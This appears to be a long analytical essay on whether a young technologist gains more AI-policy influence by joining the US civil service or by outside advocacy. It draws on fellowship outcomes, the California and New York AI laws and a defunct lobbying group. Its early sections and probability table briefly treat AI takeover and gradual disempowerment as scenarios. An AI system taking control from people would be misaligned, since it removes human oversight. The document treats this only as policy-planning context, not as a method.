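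The opposite outcome is an "absent Leviathan", a state that can no longer govern because companies and other private groups have adopted AI faster. Forethought's interview with Hammond covers two ways this could begin. People could use AI to flood courts and regulators with more cases than they can handle, and private services could replace some of what governments do. A senior official in such a state would keep their title and staff but have little effect on events.

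Ball has moved towards the view that companies matter more. He considers the leading AI companies a new centre of political and economic power, and he joined OpenAI in 2026 because he thought he couldn't understand them from outside. He expects them to make more of the most consequential decisions before releasing a model, when rules triggered by a release don't yet apply. But he also thinks governments and AI companies depend on each other. Governments need the companies' models for national security, and the state could, in principle, commandeer the companies' computing power. If he is right, officials will still have some bargaining power.

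Gradual disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over society without anyone seizing power. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI supplies the income and the labour, governments have less reason to serve them. Governments could also use AI to influence what people believe, making it harder for them to organise against their loss of influence.

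*Position* compares this future with states that live off oil and therefore neglect their people. It overstates the comparison by wrongly claiming that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a rich democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Its example suggests that governments can stay responsive after they stop depending on their citizens' work, if the right institutions already exist.

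The main reply to the gradual disempowerment argument is that ordinary citizens might lose power, but probably not everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that fairly few people control the leading governments and AI companies, and doubts that they could lose power if their AI systems do what they want. If this is right, gradual disempowerment would be terrible for most people but might make the most senior government posts more powerful. However, people in those posts could keep their formal authority while losing real power, as the British monarchy did.

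*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to get it back. Handing many tasks to AI doesn't meet that standard by itself. An official who preserves a court's ability to overturn an AI system's decision could therefore do a lot of good, even in a government that uses AI for almost everything.

### Whether seniority would still count

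Suppose governments do keep their power. AI could still do most of the work that people now climb the policy ladder by doing.

Bullock and colleagues use a policy analyst as their example. An AI agent could send out sub-agents to review licensing regulations, check case law and contact outside parties for data. It would then combine their findings into a recommendation for a human administrator to approve or reject. This work is uncomfortably close to the Commerce job, especially if that job is processing chip licences. The administrator's role is more secure, and Bullock and colleagues expect many public servants to end up supervising AI agents.

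Ball cites Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that cut missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20, as an example of how far staffing could fall. If policy offices shrank anywhere near as much, there would be few junior jobs to start from. People already in government might benefit, because they would have experience that later applicants could not get.

Ball expects AGI to change the entire nature of government. He told 80,000 Hours that the federal government once had about 1,000 employees, and that the ideal government after AGI might be "much smaller and much more like the 18th century". AI would run the technical administration, and people at the top would make the political decisions. For example, people would decide whether to go to war and what outcome to seek, while AI would work out which equipment to buy and where to put it.

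This future would be much worse for career executives than for political appointees or members of Congress, because career executives spend much of their time running technical administration. Someone who expects it might do better to work for a congressional committee or a campaign than to climb the civil service. But those jobs usually tie a person to one party, and the few posts at the top would be even harder to get than today.

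The posts that remained could be extremely powerful. Bullock and colleagues warn that, without deliberate safeguards, AI could leave very few people making a government's decisions. If nine in ten senior posts disappeared and the rest became ten times as influential, an entrant's expected influence would stay the same, but the chance of having any would fall by 90%.

A senior official could also keep the right to decide but approve whatever AI recommends. AI systems might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, so an official who checked everything would slow the office down.

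Taking AI advice doesn't necessarily mean giving up influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, treats deference as disempowering only if it distorts someone's view of reality or leads to judgements that aren't really their own. When Ball drafted the Action Plan, he asked AI to list every legal power available on an issue, then chose the policies himself. An official who can't tell when such a list leaves out the best option has much less influence.

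Government's slowness to adopt AI may protect senior officials for some time. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ball says that public-records laws discourage officials from asking AI for advice, and that an agency that has cut staff can't easily move the savings into its technology budget. Young staffers get around this by using AI on their personal accounts, sometimes to help draft laws.

Even good AI work can stall if nobody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a system that correctly identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. A senior official who can get an office to act would still be useful there. But companies can more easily move faster than a government this slow, so the slowness that keeps senior officials useful may also weaken the government.

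### How likely lasting influence has to be

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists possible results of building AGI, from governments adapting with little disruption to an AI takeover. The table below groups these into four outcomes and assumes a 20% chance that AI takes control from people, suddenly or gradually. If AI doesn't take control, the table uses Taylor's 20% estimate for extreme concentration of power on a 2035 timeline and splits the remaining probability equally between the first two outcomes. As in the earlier comparison, a senior post has an influence of 20 unless something reduces it.

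| Outcome after transformative AI | Illustrative chance | Influence of a senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Governments decide, and senior officials still shape the decisions | 32% | 20 |
| Governments decide, but AI does the staff work and a few leaders make the choices | 32% | Near 0 for a career executive, well above 20 for one of the leaders |
| A company or small group holds nearly all power | 16% | Near 0, unless the new rulers need the official |
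| AI systems decide, and people can't regain control | 20% | 0 |

A career executive has lasting influence only in the first outcome, which has a 32% chance on these figures. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the newcomer is to become senior. By the end of 2036, the advocate is ahead by 0.95 points on importance alone and by 1.8 points with Levin's leverage multipliers. An analyst who becomes senior and keeps that influence gains 6.4 points on the advocate after that, or 2.08 with leverage. An analyst who isn't promoted scores 4 after that, the same as the advocate, and so never closes the earlier gap.

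The ladder therefore breaks even when

**chance of becoming senior × chance that influence lasts = 15%**

or 87% with leverage included. The calculation assumes that the advocate's influence lasts or disappears along with the official's.

| Chance of becoming senior | Chance of lasting influence needed, on importance alone | Chance needed with leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 87% |
| 50% | 30% | Can't break even |
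| 25% | 59% | Can't break even |
| 10% | Can't break even | Can't break even |

At 32%, working up through government is only just worthwhile on importance alone for the person Ord had in mind, who has perhaps a 50% chance of a senior AI policy post by 2035, and it isn't worthwhile for someone with a 25% chance. If leverage is also counted, it is worthwhile only for someone who is nearly certain both to be promoted and to keep their influence.

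The break-even figures would be the same if transformative AI arrived at the end of 2032 instead of 2036, because the analyst and the advocate have equal influence in the years between. A larger uncertainty is whether Greenblatt's 40% already allows for the chance that people lose control, which Levin doesn't say. If it does, the 20% in the table counts that risk twice.

The result also changes if advocates lose their influence after 2036 while officials at every level keep theirs. In that case, a newcomer with a one in ten chance of promotion breaks even on importance alone if officials' influence has a 42% chance of lasting. But if AI also does junior officials' work, so that only promoted officials have any influence, the same newcomer can't break even at all.

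An ordinary newcomer shouldn't take the Commerce job mainly for the influence it might bring after transformative AI. The job is a much safer choice if the newcomer would soon be drafting chip rules as an analyst with an influence of 4. The analyst's influence would then match the advocate's through 2036, so the job would be no worse even if late influence were worth nothing.

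## What happened to people who entered between 2018 and 2024

Every influence figure in these calculations has been a guess. People who entered AI policy between 2018 and 2024 have had two to eight years to gain influence, so evidence from their careers could replace some of these guesses. The programmes that helped them enter have published a fair amount about how many stayed in policy, but little about how senior they became or what they changed.

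### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Fellowship began as Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) technology policy fellowship. The fellowship's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He recalls in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring technical people with no policy experience was risky and that few programmes could train them. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, and Zwetsloot then moved the programme to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Both programmes' totals include the 2022 class, so adding them together counts it twice.

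The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows in full-time positions since 2022, and another 35 were due to start in 2026, according to one of its job adverts. In its 2026 call for applications, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, Horizon reports that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, put the share at 100% in an earlier assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, but thought it was too early to judge how the fellowship affected their careers.

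The 90% figure includes alumni who went to think tanks as well as those who went into government. If a third of those who stayed in policy went to think tanks, about 60% of all alumni went into government. Horizon mentions alumni at the State Department and the Pentagon, but the call doesn't give their number or rank. The 90% figure also counts the move people made after the fellowship, and some may have moved again since.

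At least one fellow quickly got a permanent job. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its AI fellow full-time by October 2023, according to an aide in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he cited a fellow who had helped run a government programme distributing free COVID tests and masks. He expected many of the benefits to be more nebulous and to take longer.

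People with less than three years of full-time work and no PhD typically enter Horizon, the best-known AI policy fellowship, as junior fellows. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, initially for six months, so Horizon would not place the 24-year-old at Commerce. The Commerce offer would therefore get a new graduate into government sooner than Horizon would.

### TechCongress

TechCongress started with two fellows in 2016 and, by its own count, had placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress as of June 2026. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the first 130, or 27%, became full-time congressional staff. The wording is unclear about whether all 35 still work there.

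Of the five who made the move in 2025, two became legislative assistants to members of the House, one became a policy adviser to a senator, and two joined committee staffs. All five cover technology, and two handle export controls. After about a year in Congress, they had jobs in which they were responsible for a subject but could not decide anything alone.

A few early fellows rose much higher. In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), the founder, Travis Moore, said that one of the first fellows had been a deputy assistant secretary at Commerce and that another was policy director of the Pentagon's AI centre. Both reached these posts within five years of the first class's arrival. But the original fellowship requires at least six years of professional experience, and some fellows have had 20, so their careers up to that point were longer than five years.

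Others went back to technology companies. Moore mentioned one former fellow who was on Microsoft's AI ethics team and another who ran security for Google's Chrome browser. He counted these as successes because senior people at such companies make decisions that affect the public.

TechCongress has said that, overall, over two-thirds of its fellows "stay in the public sector". TechCongress (2025) instead says that two-thirds work in "the public sector and social impact spaces", which could include a charity unconnected to government. Someone deciding whether the fellowship leads to a government career would want to know how many fellows fit only the second description.

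### CSET's early staff and RAND's fellows

CSET grew from two people in 2019 to 63 full-time staff in 2023, according to its annual report (CSET 2023). CSET also says its early research laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act. Several of its first staff went to work at the White House within about two years. There seems to be no full public list of where the early staff went, so the share who entered government is unknown.

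RAND's fellows are even harder to track. Horizon's figures include the fellows it has placed at RAND, but RAND does not seem to have published a comparable count for the people it recruits itself.

| Group | Size | Known outcome | Number in government now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, including Open Philanthropy's 2022 class | More than 80 placed, plus 35 in 2026 | Over 90% of alumni moved to policy or government | Not published |
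| TechCongress | Nearly 140 by June 2026 | 35 of the first 130 became congressional staff | Not published |
| CSET's early staff | 2 people in 2019, 63 by 2023 | At least three worked in the White House | Unknown, but none of those three |
| RAND's fellows | No public count found | Unknown | Unknown |

### From entry to a decision

The three from CSET, Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, all worked on the chip export controls that the Biden administration announced in October 2022. These controls are probably the most consequential AI policy that anyone from these groups helped make.

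Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the administration in March 2021. CSET lists him with titles at both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. Chhabra became the council's senior director for technology and national security. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* reports that in the spring of 2022 the two had breakfast with Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls at Commerce, and told him they were planning something big and would need his help. Matheny had already left when the administration announced the controls about six months later, 19 months after he arrived.

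It is hard to say how much any one of them mattered. Several former officials interviewed for the same article thought Chhabra's determination and skill with the bureaucracy were central. Estevez recalled that he and Chhabra argued all the time but agreed on the direction, which suggests that some kind of controls might have passed without either of them. Chhabra also already had government experience, having served on the National Security Council staff and written speeches for a defence secretary, according to Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*. He now leads national security policy at Anthropic and still argues for strong export controls.

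Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI. Matheny hired him into the White House in 2021, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The article also cites the news site Semafor, which described him as one of the key architects of the chip controls. He later became a director at the National Security Council, and by December 2024 he was the White House special adviser for AI, according to his introduction in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He left in 2025 and now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*. He went from outsider to the president's AI adviser in under four years, but he already had a PhD and two published books on cybersecurity when he started.

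The Wire China (2025) reports that the second Trump administration treated chip controls as negotiable in trade talks with China. In August 2025 the administration lifted a ban on selling two chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in exchange for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump had imposed that ban himself, so lifting it did not undo the 2022 controls.

Victoria Houed's career is closer to what a young technologist might expect. She had been a software engineer and product manager before TechCongress placed her with House Speaker Nancy Pelosi in 2020. She worked on COVID relief, and TechCongress credits her with helping to secure $7 billion for internet access. She then worked at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, before becoming director of AI policy and strategy in the Commerce Department's Office of the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs. By mid-2025 she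 had left government to work on making public benefits easier to apply for. The internet funding came from her first policy job and wasn't about AI, and TechCongress names no particular decision from her time as an AI policy director. This account comes from Houed and the programme, so it probably presents her work favourably.

Daniel Remler spent three years at the State Department, where he led AI policy in what CNAS (2025) calls the "former" office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology. CNAS, the Washington think tank that hired him in December 2025, says he co-wrote the department's first technology diplomacy strategy. The strategy is a documented result within three years, but it is weaker evidence of influence than an export control because other officials can ignore it.

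All of these people joined at a senior or middle level or through a fellowship, rather than working their way up from a junior post. Their careers are evidence that a capable person can affect policy within three years of entering. It is too early to test the guess that 10% of entrants reach a senior post, because someone who took a junior federal job in 2018 would still be many years from the usual age of promotion to the Senior Executive Service.

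### How much a fellowship changes a career

Horizon's 90% might be high because the fellowship is good or because it selects people who would have gone into policy anyway. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), from Harvard's People Lab, is the best evidence for separating these explanations. It compared public-service fellows with finalists who didn't get an offer or a placement.

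The study covers 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of four American programmes. The best known is the Presidential Management Fellows Program, and the others are Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. None is an AI policy programme. A workforce database built from public professional profiles supplied up to ten years of each person's work history before applying and up to nine years afterwards.

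Linos and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the fellows' rate of government employment changed after the programme and subtracted the change among finalists over the same period. To use invented figures, if the fellows' rate rose from 20% to 80% and the finalists' rose from 20% to 50%, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier rates removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one group having more government experience from the start.

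The gap between fellows and finalists was thirty points in the year immediately after the fellowship. It shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows and finalists were about equally likely to be employed, so the programmes seem to have changed where people worked rather than whether they worked.

Of the finalists who did not become fellows, 57% still worked in government at some point in the following years. But they were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector.

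The method assumes that, without the programme, both groups would have moved into government at the same rate, which may be wrong. Selectors probably turned down some finalists for seeming less suited to government, and some who weren't placed may have lost interest or found a better job. Either would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

The effect could also be smaller for AI fellowships. Some public fellowships let the agency hire the fellow directly at the end, which avoids a federal hiring process that takes 98 days on average. Fellows paid by a nonprofit often have to go through that process. But AI specialists with no contacts in Washington may need a fellowship more than the average applicant does.

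If the effect is the same for Horizon, and 90% of fellows stay in policy compared with 60% of similar finalists, the fellowship would be responsible for a third of its fellows' policy careers. Of the 35 fellows in the 2026 cohort, about 32 would stay in policy, including ten or eleven who would not have done so without the fellowship.

Those additional people matter only if they achieve more in government than they would have elsewhere. That is probably true of someone who would otherwise have become a management consultant, but it might not be true of someone who would have joined an advocacy group. The study also counts any federal, state or local job as government employment, so its results don't separate junior jobs from senior ones.

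### Criticism of funder-backed fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had given $30 million in 2017.

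The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows shouldn't draft laws on subjects where their backers stood to gain. Some AI researchers worried that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and other current harms.

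Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that partly contradicts the claim about screening. According to the document, the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but candidates didn't need any particular worldview.

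Other outlets covered the story within a week. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) presented it as Silicon Valley trying to influence officials from the inside, and *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported on think tanks with similar backers. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that such fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their funders.

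Cruz's objection also applied to CSET, which got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy when Matheny and Buchanan left for the White House. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls. But the documents the Washington Examiner obtained show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary each month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying him to work in the White House. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

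The criticism doesn't seem to have shrunk the programme. Horizon's cohorts have more than doubled since launch, and the 2026 cohort is its largest. Buchanan pointed out that Trump has also used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. In June 2026, Transformer quoted Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who considered privately funded fellowships broadly positive but asked why Congress didn't just hire the experts itself.

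It may have harmed individual fellows in ways that the totals don't capture. An office that wanted to avoid bad press could keep a fellow away from AI bills, and nobody would report it. A link to Moskovitz, a prominent donor to Democratic causes, could also make a later Republican appointment harder to get. Both effects are plausible, but no public evidence shows how common they are.

The attention has made influence harder to study. When Politico asked about the fellows, Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", and Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with a plan to license AI companies. Offices have a reason to play down a fellow's role, and critics and fundraisers have reasons to exaggerate it.

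### The 2025 dismissals

The second Trump administration removed hundreds of thousands of career civil servants in its first year, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *2025-2026 Impact Report*. Nobody seems to have published how many people from the AI policy cohorts were among them.

Horizon's 90% retention figure counts alumni with any full-time role in policy, so it would include someone who lost a job at the State Department and joined a think tank. The share of alumni in government could therefore have fallen sharply in 2025 without changing the figure.

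There are some signs that people are leaving government. Remler left the State Department for CNAS at the end of that year, though CNAS doesn't give his reason. The Beeck Center announced that Georgetown University and the Federation of American Scientists had set up two fellowships for technologists, lawyers and policymakers who had recently worked in the federal government. These programmes keep some expertise in policy, but the fellows no longer have official authority. Buchanan's departure is different because White House advisers normally leave when a new president takes office.

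Congress hires its own staff, so the cuts to executive agencies didn't directly threaten TechCongress alumni working in Congress. The five newest of these staffers got their jobs in the same year as the dismissals. Executive agencies were also still open to newcomers. By mid-2026 Horizon was advertising an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced professionals in executive offices as soon as possible.

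The dismissals weaken one of the civil service's main attractions for the 24-year-old, which is that a career official can stay through several administrations. An analyst who joins Commerce in 2027 may have to rebuild their career after the 2028 election or even sooner.

### Why placement is not influence

The most detailed account of what fellows do is an old one, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), which draws on interviews with ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and two had worked on bills. One fellow thought letters could shame the recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate.

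Two bills among ten fellows is a low number partly because five of the ten were still serving when Shorr interviewed them, in only their third month. The interviews suggest that fellows became useful quickly. One noticed in the first month that an agency hadn't updated its privacy protections as the law required. But Shorr wrote that the project wasn't designed to judge performance or look for weaknesses, so we can't tell from it how many fellows made little difference.

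One of Shorr's interviewees defined success as doing something impressive that the boss gets credit for. In a count of placements, a fellow who did that would count the same as one who spent the year answering constituents' emails.

Programmes also choose people who are likely to do well. TechCongress received 200 to 300 applications per cycle in 2021. Zwetsloot said Horizon has to select people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run, and that it avoids paying fellows so much that it attracts anyone else. This is sensible if the aim is to fill government jobs, but it means a high retention rate is partly a result of whom Horizon admits.

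Counting only government jobs would miss people who may still affect policy from outside government. Chhabra, for example, would count as a loss because he moved to Anthropic, though he still works on national security policy. A useful study would record both where people work and what they changed.

A study could follow fellows and finalists for ten years and record each person's rank, subject and employer every year. To measure influence, researchers could pick fellows at random instead of letting programmes choose the success stories, then compare policy drafts with final texts and interview colleagues, including people who opposed the policy. A programme with more good finalists than places could choose among the closest candidates by lottery, which would remove most of the doubt about whether the fellows and the finalists who missed out were alike.

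Retention would be fairly easy to study this way. If 90% of fellows and 60% of finalists stay in policy, about 30 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seniority would be much harder to study because fewer people reach senior posts and the gap between the groups may be smaller. If 10% of fellows and 5% of finalists eventually reach one, the same chance of detecting the difference would require about 430 people in each group, far more than Horizon and TechCongress have placed combined.

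A ten-year study of the 2026 cohort would not produce results until 2036, too late to help anyone who expects transformative AI sooner. Linos and colleagues avoided that wait by looking up the public profiles of people who had applied years earlier. TechCongress could do the same with its finalists since 2016, and Horizon with its finalists since 2022, probably within a few months.

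## Working inside government compared with advocacy and analysis outside

The calculations so far use a steady influence of 4 for the advocacy job, which is only a guess. Two state AI laws and a Washington lobbying group that closed in 2025 provide some evidence to check it against.

Outside government, think-tank researchers develop and analyse policies, and lobbyists explain them to legislators and their staff. Public campaigners try to change what voters demand, and election workers try to change who holds office.

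### Who shaped the California and New York laws

California's campaign began partly with a private conversation. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says someone asked the blogger's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. On the drive to his office, she worked out what to say. A few months later, she heard that he had been thinking hard about how to help.

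In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for a report. Wiener designed a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action officially sponsored it. (California lets outside groups sponsor a bill that a legislator introduces.) Encode, a youth-led nonprofit, was also one of the main groups behind a coalition of more than 20 organizations supporting the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

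These groups helped get a law passed but couldn't protect everything in it. To reduce opposition, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped both independent audits and whistleblower protections for contractors. The experts' report shaped the bill within a year of the veto, but the audits and contractor protections were two of its main proposals.

Changing a few words could greatly change what companies had to report. After an edit on 5 September 2025, they had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft led to injury or death. Thomas Woodside, a machine learning expert at the Secure AI Project, explained in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards, so a report made only after an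 injury might come too late.

Nobody has taken credit for the late edits. Wiener's communications director said they came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, an industry group. Legislative officials later refused to release records of Wiener's contacts with the industry, according to San Francisco Public Press. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the final text came from people inside government.

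New York's RAISE Act came from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. After the legislature passed it, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version left out a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", The American Prospect reports. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless her changes were accepted, then negotiated a compromise with Bores, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise kept California's law as its base, with a few changes to strengthen it (City & State, 2025). Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

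Opponents of the act also worked from outside. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that one industry-backed group spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of Hochul's edits, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched an ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said someone who had reviewed the edits. If this guess is right, election spending affected a law months before anyone voted.

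Supporters had less money. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) says it helped organise a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents. The letter may have helped prevent a veto, but it didn't save the original bill.

California's campaign therefore also influenced New York, though not entirely in the way its supporters wanted. It gave Hochul a finished law to copy, but that law was weaker than the bill on her desk. Without California's law, she might have accepted a stronger law or vetoed the bill.

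Outside groups can evidently help pass a law in less time than most civil servants take to reach a senior post. Newsom signed SB 53 about 21 months after California's 2024 session began. The work probably started earlier, since Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes a "multi-year campaign". But one official could delay the result for a long time. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years.

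The people known to have had the final say were elected politicians, and civil servants are not promoted into those jobs. A newcomer who wanted to influence these laws from inside government would have done better as an aide to Wiener, Bores or one of the governors than as a civil servant.

### What 406 meetings achieved

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system for advanced models. It ran out of money in 2025. A former employee's account, *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, reports 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, most of them in the second year. The group also held eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers.

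Offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills in three cases, or one for every 135 meetings. If the group averaged eight employees, that is about one for every five years of one person's work. The edits included broader powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. Most bills fail, and an edit achieves little if its bill does.

CAIP showed other signs of influence. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the offices sponsoring them quoted it in press releases. It also endorsed two congressional candidates, one of whom, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI companies in language similar to CAIP's candidate survey. But Kean might have asked similar questions anyway. On whether the work had an impact, the former employee says "we don't really know".

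A CAIP staff member wrote this account, but is frank about the organisation's mistakes. CAIP hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early. One person who left had become less hopeful that Congress would pass significant AI legislation in the next few years. A better-run group might achieve more with the same number of meetings.

CAIP's record gives little reason to think that a new advocate has four times the influence of a new analyst, but the advocate can have the higher payoff with less than that. The advocate's influence is constant, so it only has to exceed the payoff of an analyst with a one in ten chance of promotion, which was 3.69 on importance alone and 2.41 with leverage included.

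An outside job can also disappear quickly, because advocates depend on donors somewhat as political appointees depend on the president. CAIP's donors were eager to give six-figure sums in 2024, but most funders rejected it in 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress.

Advocacy isn't always quick to enter either. Most AI safety advocates have more than ten years of experience, according to the former CAIP employee, and there are few openings for people early in their careers. The 24-year-old's offer is therefore unusual and might not be available again in 2029.

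### Whether funders neglected advocacy

Green-Lowe blamed the balance between research and advocacy in US AI governance as well as CAIP's own problems. In 2025 he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the index to his series of posts, argues that this ratio is backwards and that most governance research is too abstract to help in politics. He also wrote that good ideas don't spread or become law by themselves.

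*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* answers three reasons for waiting, which are that nobody is sure which policies would help, that the field hasn't learned how to advocate, and that it lacks senior politicians. On the first, it argues that AI developers should at least have to consult someone else, such as an auditor or insurer, before releasing a billion-dollar model. It argues that many such rules would clearly be better than none, even if experts still disagree about which is best. Its claim that willpower, flexibility and funding can solve the recruitment problem is less convincing.

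Green-Lowe was trying to save an advocacy group, so he had a reason to see the field this way. CAIP's former employee began with a similar view but partly changed it after talking to people who knew the funders. Few funders seemed to oppose advocacy altogether, but many wanted exceptional leaders because a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law. Other advocacy groups had raised money, including one that received large grants from Open Philanthropy, which suggests that CAIP's funding trouble was partly due to its own weaknesses.

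The spending estimates are very rough. The former employee was 90% confident that direct lobbying received between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding. A best guess of 2.5% would be about $20 million out of $800 million a year. The estimate would be higher if it included broader advocacy. Think tanks such as RAND and CSET also do some work that is hard to classify.

Having three researchers for every advocate doesn't show that researchers should change jobs. One more advocate would add three times as much as one more researcher if research and advocacy were equally valuable overall and each had the diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt assumes, but whether they are equally valuable is part of the dispute. SB 53 followed an expert report, which is evidence that at least some research gets used. A shortage of good advocates is a reason to become an advocate only for someone who would probably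 be good at advocacy.

### Elmore's argument about timelines

Some advocates think people spend too much time on forecasts. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) argues that a strong plan shouldn't change whenever a new model comes out. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. She thinks a pause would help whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten.

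She also criticises people who abandon a project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one. The first project might have done more good even before 2029, because projects usually achieve something on the way to their peak. For example, a PhD student can organise other students long before graduating.

Levin replied that dates affect which politicians to persuade, whether the eventual decision-makers will remember what campaigners said in 2025, and whether graduate school is worth the delay. Another commenter thought that even pause campaigners need to know how soon to expect warning shots, incidents that show the danger without causing a catastrophe. A third cited the researcher Carl Shulman's concern that asking for a pause too early could make people less willing to agree when it matters most. Elmore answered that people need time to get used to the idea, and that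 campaigners can't time their request so precisely.

Elmore is probably right that a good demand can suit many timelines, but the value of a career can depend on timelines much more than the value of the policy it promotes. A campaigner can call for a pause next week, whereas someone who plans to impose one as a senior official may not have the authority until 2037. Elmore herself considers individual career planning one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

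Benjamin Todd agreed that nobody should revise their plans every month but thought many people should still build influence for the 2030s. He estimated that building career capital, organisations or a movement could give someone about ten times as much leverage, enough to make up for the chance of being too late. By that estimate, the effort is worthwhile if it has more than a one in ten chance of succeeding in time. A newcomer's chance of becoming senior in time is below one in ten, even on Ord's forecast. Todd's argument therefore supports building an advocacy group or a specialist reputation more than working up through the civil service in the ordinary way.

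### The routes side by side

These are rough judgements about typical jobs, and a good post on any route can beat a bad one on another.

| | Government ladder | Think-tank research | Lobbying and briefing | Public campaigning | Election work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | A year or two in a good office, often decades to a senior post | Months to years | Weeks for a meeting, years for a law | Hard to predict | Usually the next election |
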